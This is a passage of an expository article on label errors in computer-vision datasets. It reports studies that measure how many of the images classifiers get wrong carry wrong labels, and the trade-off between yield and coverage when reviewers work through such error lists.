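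The researchers tested this on pedestrians in KITTI, a collection of street scenes. To find out which labels were wrong, they first had people search 1,497 images for every human, without help from a detector. The original data had 896 pedestrian boxes for these images. By the researchers' default criteria, 228 pedestrians had no box and another 156 had an inaccurate one. Counting only large, clear cases outside the regions marked in KITTI as ones to ignore, they conclude that at least 18% of pedestrians had a missing or inaccurate box in the original data.

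The next test measured how many of these errors the detectors could reveal. There were 330 errors among pedestrians at least 25 pixels high on whom the annotators clearly agreed. YOLOX proposed boxes for 186 of them, missing 44%, and Cascade R-CNN proposed boxes for 260, missing 21%. When small and less certain pedestrians were included, the detectors missed up to 66% of the errors.

These misses occurred because the labels for the detectors' training images also left out many small pedestrians. The detectors had seen few examples of them and so rarely proposed boxes that small. Memorisation can't explain the misses, because the detectors had trained on other images. The missing labels are the object-detection version of a consistent mistake, which holding data out doesn't fix.

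Of the elaborate scoring methods tested, only MetaDetect combined with YOLOX consistently did better than the detector's own confidence. Checking only boxes with a confidence above 0.95 revealed very few errors. A user of Bäuerle's tool who checked only the highest single-item scores could similarly miss many errors.

The approach saves time. Drawing a box by hand took 44 seconds on average, and someone then had to check it. Checking a box with the simplest question, "Is the object a pedestrian?", took 38 seconds for all 11 answers together. Most of the automatic methods found 150 to 200 errors in no more time than the fastest manual approach. But the simplest question also introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues warn that careless checking can add more errors than it removes. Splitting the question in two and collecting extra answers for disputed boxes took 78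 seconds but caused fewer mistakes. The MNIST participants made few wrong changes, but they were working with digits, which nearly everyone can read.

A follow-up by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, covered four datasets and more classes. They compared new annotations with the original ones and found that wrong classes were rare. In the validation images of COCO, they counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 inaccurate ones and only 254 with the wrong class. They call missing boxes the main source of label errors in all four datasets. But when they excluded the many small or doubtful objects, counting only those at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, inaccurate boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four. Existing methods for finding label errors, which had done well on artificial errors, had trouble with the real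 ones.

The follow-up also found that annotators who saw a proposed class were more likely to choose it than those who did not. The effect was clear for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but hardly present for KITTI. Bäuerle's tool displays the classifier's probabilities next to the selected image, which could have the same effect on an ambiguous picture. Hiding the probabilities until the user has chosen a label would make the user's judgement a more independent check on the model.

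## How many misclassified images carry a wrong label

A reviewer who works through a list of misclassified images needs to know how many of them have wrong labels, and how many wrong labels the list misses. To measure both, someone has to relabel the whole dataset, including the images the model got right. People have done this twice for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which researchers commonly use as a test set. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a study from Meta, Guo (2026) ran 103 published classifiers on these images and compared their errors with both sets of new labels. Guo is mainly concerned with benchmarks whose builders keep only the images that models get wrong, but the results also apply to tools for finding label errors, because a list of misclassified images is selected in the same way.

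### Two relabellings of the same images

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced the first set of new labels, ReaL ("reassessed labels"). Six models proposed classes for each image, and the researchers added the original label to the list. If all six models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed class was present. The researchers combined the answers using a method that estimates each person's error rate. Under ReaL, an original label is wrong if it is not among the accepted classes.

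Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet images from scratch. The team, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, trained seven annotators, who first studied the images in each class and wrote down what the class contained. The annotators then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, and could use suggestions from models. Under the resulting labels, called ReImageNet, an original label is wrong if no box in the image has that class or an equivalent one, such as "notebook" for "laptop".

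Guo set aside the 2% of images on which an annotator was unsure. The relabellings agree on 86% of the remaining 48,912:

| | Right under ReaL | Wrong under ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Right under ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong under ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

Most of this agreement is on labels that both relabellings accept. With these error rates, they would agree on 77% of the images even if their verdicts were unrelated. Of the 5,410 labels that ReImageNet finds wrong, ReaL also finds only 56% wrong. ReaL cannot catch a mistake that all six models had learned, because nobody looked at those images.

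Some labels also can't be judged from a quick look at a thumbnail. Volkov and colleagues show a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that is really a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to a non-expert, and the team confirmed the error by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The overall error rates are more reliable than the verdict on any one image. The figures below are based on ReImageNet unless marked as ReaL.

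### Yield and coverage

ReImageNet finds 11.1% of all the labels wrong. Among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, 28% had a wrong label, a little less than the third assumed for the invented night photos. Guo then selected the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels all got wrong. Of the 1,833 with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label (69% under ReaL).

These percentages measure yield, the share of checked images that turn out to have a wrong label. Coverage is the share of all wrong labels that the selection contains. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, f the share of images selected and c the coverage, then

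yield = π × c / f.

This holds because a dataset of N images has N × π wrong labels, and N × π × c of them are among the N × f selected images. Rearranging the formula gives the coverage from figures that Guo reports. The ResNet-50 misclassified 23.5% of the images, so its coverage is 0.276 × 0.2355 / 0.1106 = 0.59. The unanimous failures make up 3.75% of the images, so their coverage is 0.61 × 0.0375 / 0.1106 = 0.21.

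| Images selected | Share of all images | Yield | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Misclassified by one ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 28% | 59% |
| Misclassified by at least 40 of 66 models | 15% | 38% | about 50% |
| Misclassified by at least 50 of 66 models | 11% | 42% | about 43% |
| Misclassified by all 66 models | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Guo found that yield depends mainly on how many images remain, and much less on how the selection is made stricter. Each time the list is halved, yield rises by a factor of about 1.4, but coverage falls to about 0.7 times its previous value because the list is half as long.

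With a better classifier, as with a stricter selection, a developer will spend less time on false alarms but find fewer of the wrong labels. Wrong labels made up 18% of the errors of AlexNet, an old network with 56.5% accuracy, and 42% of the errors of the most accurate of the 66 models. By the same formula, AlexNet's longer list of errors includes about 70% of the wrong labels, and the best model's list about 44%.

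The yield at the strict end may be somewhat too high, because ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from models, and Penquitt and colleagues found that such suggestions can sway people's choices. On an image that 66 classifiers got wrong, the suggestions would often favour another class over the original label. However, in an earlier trial on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer, or added it to theirs, only about half of the time.

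### Spending a reviewing budget

The ResNet-50 is one of the 66 models, so its list of errors includes all the unanimous failures. The images therefore fall into three groups that a reviewer can check in order. Northcutt and colleagues, in their audit of ten test sets, had experts check ImageNet labels at an average of 67 seconds per image, which gives a rough idea of the time needed:

| Group | Images | Wrong labels | Yield | Time for one expert |
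|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 66 models wrong | 1,833 | about 1,120 | 61% | 34 hours |
| ResNet-50 wrong, at least one other model right | 9,685 | about 2,060 | 21% | 180 hours |
| ResNet-50 right | 37,394 | about 2,230 | 6% | 700 hours |

For a reviewer with 34 hours, the unanimous failures are clearly the best choice. In the same time, the reviewer would find about 500 wrong labels in a random sample of the ResNet-50's errors, and about 200 in a random sample of the whole dataset. But correcting the unanimous failures lowers the dataset's share of wrong labels only from 11.1% to 8.8%. Correcting the rest of the ResNet-50's errors as well lowers it to 4.6%, but takes more than six times as long in total. The decision to continue should be based on the 21% yield of those remaining errors, not the 28% average for the ResNet-50's whole list.

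The wrong labels in the third group also inflate the model's measured accuracy, because they match its wrong predictions. If a reviewer corrects labels only on the misclassified images, measured accuracy will stay 4.6 percentage points too high.

A reviewer who wants to estimate the dataset's error rate, rather than list its errors, should sample from all the images, because the unanimous failures alone would suggest a rate of 61%. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) estimated ReImageNet's rate of wrong labels to within two percentage points after a median of 1,539 random checks. Their method lets a reviewer look at the result after every check and stop at any time without invalidating the margin of error. Directing the checks towards classes with more uncertain labels reduced the median to 1,394. The method corrects for this uneven sampling by giving more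 weight to images that were less likely to be selected, which is possible only if every image has some chance of selection.

### Wrong, ambiguous and hard images

A misclassified image may have a label that is correct but incomplete, like the photo of a park bench labelled "sunglasses" in the DendroMap scenario. ReImageNet gives several labels to a third of ImageNet's images. Volkov and colleagues explain that the original label usually reflects the search query that found the photo, and that this query may not name the most prominent object.

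Guo counts an image's label as correct if its class is anywhere among the labelled objects. By this rule, the label is wrong in 61% of the 1,833 unanimous failures. In another 26%, the label is right but the image shows several labelled objects. In only 11%, about 200 images, the label is right, the image has one labelled object, and no model predicts a class present in the image. These are the images to examine for the models' real weaknesses.

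Under a stricter rule that counted every image with several labelled objects as a label problem, the rate would be 87% among the unanimous failures and 41% in the whole dataset. The rate among the failures would then be only about twice the overall rate, compared with more than five times under Guo's rule.

The same distinction explains much of the spread in published error rates for ImageNet. Northcutt and colleagues first reported 5.8%, after crowd workers had reviewed the 5,440 images flagged by confident learning. They then had experts check one flagged and one unflagged image per class, where possible:

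| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 28% | 7% |
| Original and suggested classes both present | 13% | 9% |
| Original label right | 59% | 84% |

The researchers counted the first two rows as errors and estimated that the true rate was closer to 20%. Weighting only the first row by the number of flagged and unflagged images gives about 9%, not far from ReImageNet's 11.1%. The same calculation also implies that confident learning missed about two thirds of the plainly wrong labels.

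Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different models in *Trivial or impossible* and found that nearly all of them misclassified the same 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images. They concluded that label errors played only a minor part, but they identified those errors with confident learning. Guo's selection of images that at least 50 of 66 models misclassified is the same size, and 42% of its labels are wrong. Wrong labels are therefore a major cause of such failures, though most labels in the selection are right.

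Models also learn which of several correct labels the dataset tends to use. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the acceptable classes would match the original label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" images, since most also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two strong models matched the original label on 71%. Many ambiguous images therefore do not appear among the misclassified ones, and finding them requires a different search, such as one for images where the model gives two classes a high probability.

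### Unanimous failure or average confidence

Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the recorded label. A list of the images with the lowest averages, the same length as the list of unanimous failures, had a yield of 58%, compared with 61% for the unanimous failures. The two lists shared 77% of their images.

The three-point difference amounts to about 55 wrong labels. For most reviewers, it will matter more that the ranking lets them start with the most suspicious image and stop when they run out of time. The list of unanimous failures has a fixed length and no order, and it omits a mislabelled image if even one model happens to reproduce the wrong label.

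Few developers have 66 classifiers for their own data, but one model can produce a strict selection if it classifies several random crops of each image. When Guo kept only the images that a model got wrong in every crop, yield rose by a factor of 1.49 for each halving of the list, compared with 1.34 for adding more models. A systematic zoom achieved only 1.24, because with 324 crops the model has many chances to match the label. For 78% of the wrongly labelled images that the ResNet-50 had misclassified, the model predicted the wrong label for at least one crop, perhaps because that crop showed a similar object.

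### Where the curve fails

Guo used the 66 models to fit a curve that predicts the list's yield from its length. For 36 models of other kinds, the predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. But these models classified the same ImageNet images as the 66, and the curve was less accurate on other data.

The reference labels for CIFAR-10 came from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), which collected many people's answers for each test image. Guo counts a label as wrong if the most common answer is another class, which is true of 0.8% of the images, or about 80. The strictest selections contained only 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. The curve's predictions for CIFAR-10 were off by ten points on average. It underestimated the share of wrong labels in the strictest selections because good classifiers rarely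 fail on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, so these selections include few of them. The strictest selections still missed most of the wrong labels. One selection of 13 images contained seven, less than a tenth of all the wrong labels in the test set.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that as CIFAR-10 models became more accurate, people disagreed more about the labels of the images the models still got wrong.

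For a typical CIFAR-10 classifier, however, most misclassified images have the right label. In Guo's experiments, when a classifier's accuracy was between 92% and 94.5%, only 5.0% to 6.5% of the images it misclassified had wrong labels. The classifier in the DendroMap study falls in this accuracy range, so a participant picking misclassified images at random would have found a wrong label about once in 18 tries.

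The curve also fails when a model can choose among only some of the classes. ImageNet-A, a benchmark of photos that a ResNet-50 misclassifies, allows only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own images of those 200 classes. The rule selected 2.3% of them, for which the curve predicted a yield of 60%, but the measured yield was 24%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the rule selected 6.9% of the images, with a yield of 28%. The restriction removed confusions with the other 800 classes at about the same rate for correctly and wrongly labelled images, so it made the list much shorter without raising the yield. By the formula above, it also cut coverage from about 30% to 9%.

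On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected photos, the curve again underestimated the share of wrong labels at the strict end. It predicted 46% for the images that all 66 models got wrong, but a separate human relabelling found 67%. A developer with new data can't rely on the curve and should check a random sample of the selected images.

### Two benchmarks built from failures

*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) describes a benchmark of 10,980 images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops. The team flagged 3,133 images with doubtful labels, had students review them and removed 2,280, but still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

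Guo's audit suggests a much higher figure. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and according to ReImageNet, the benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32% of those with a clear annotation. One person labelled 200 images from the other half without seeing any predictions, and found the labels wrong for 41% of the 143 images they could decide on. This second figure is less reliable, because the annotator missed four of 14 known errors in a test and some images may show objects that nobody could recognise.

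The same annotator found only 10% of the labels wrong in ImageNet-A, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. That is no worse than ImageNet, although the builders started with images that a model had misclassified. They then had people choose clear photos of a single object, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the true rate could be higher.

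Guo also tested whether two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could replace the human reviewer, treating a label as wrong if both models rejected it. On ImageNet images that classifiers had misclassified, 86% of the rejected labels were wrong according to ReImageNet, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. They found 47% of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images, and on ImageNet-A they found only one of the 14 that the annotator had found. A developer who uses such models to check labels should first measure how many known errors they find in the same kind of image.

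### Accuracy, rankings and error analysis

Correcting the labels changes the order of the models very little. Guo rescored all 103 on the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. To compare the full rankings, Guo used Kendall's τ, which is

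τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

The result was 0.93, so only about 3.5% of the pairs changed places.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the best model's accuracy, because 26% of its previous errors became correct but 13% of its previous successes became errors. In those 13%, the model had predicted a class that was not in the image. A more lenient rule that accepted either the new classes or the original label raised its accuracy by eight points, partly because it still counted those predictions as correct.

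Northcutt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels left model rankings on the whole of ImageNet largely unchanged but nearly reversed them on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet fell from first of 34 models to 29th, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned more of the dataset's systematic mistakes. The reversal had little effect on the overall ranking because the mislabelled images were only about 3% of those scored.

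Wrong labels affect error analysis more than they affect model rankings, because error analysis concerns the individual images that a model gets wrong. On the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified, the 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy, and 48% of their errors were on images with wrong labels. On the 444 of these images that both relabellings confirmed to show only the labelled class, the same models averaged 44%.
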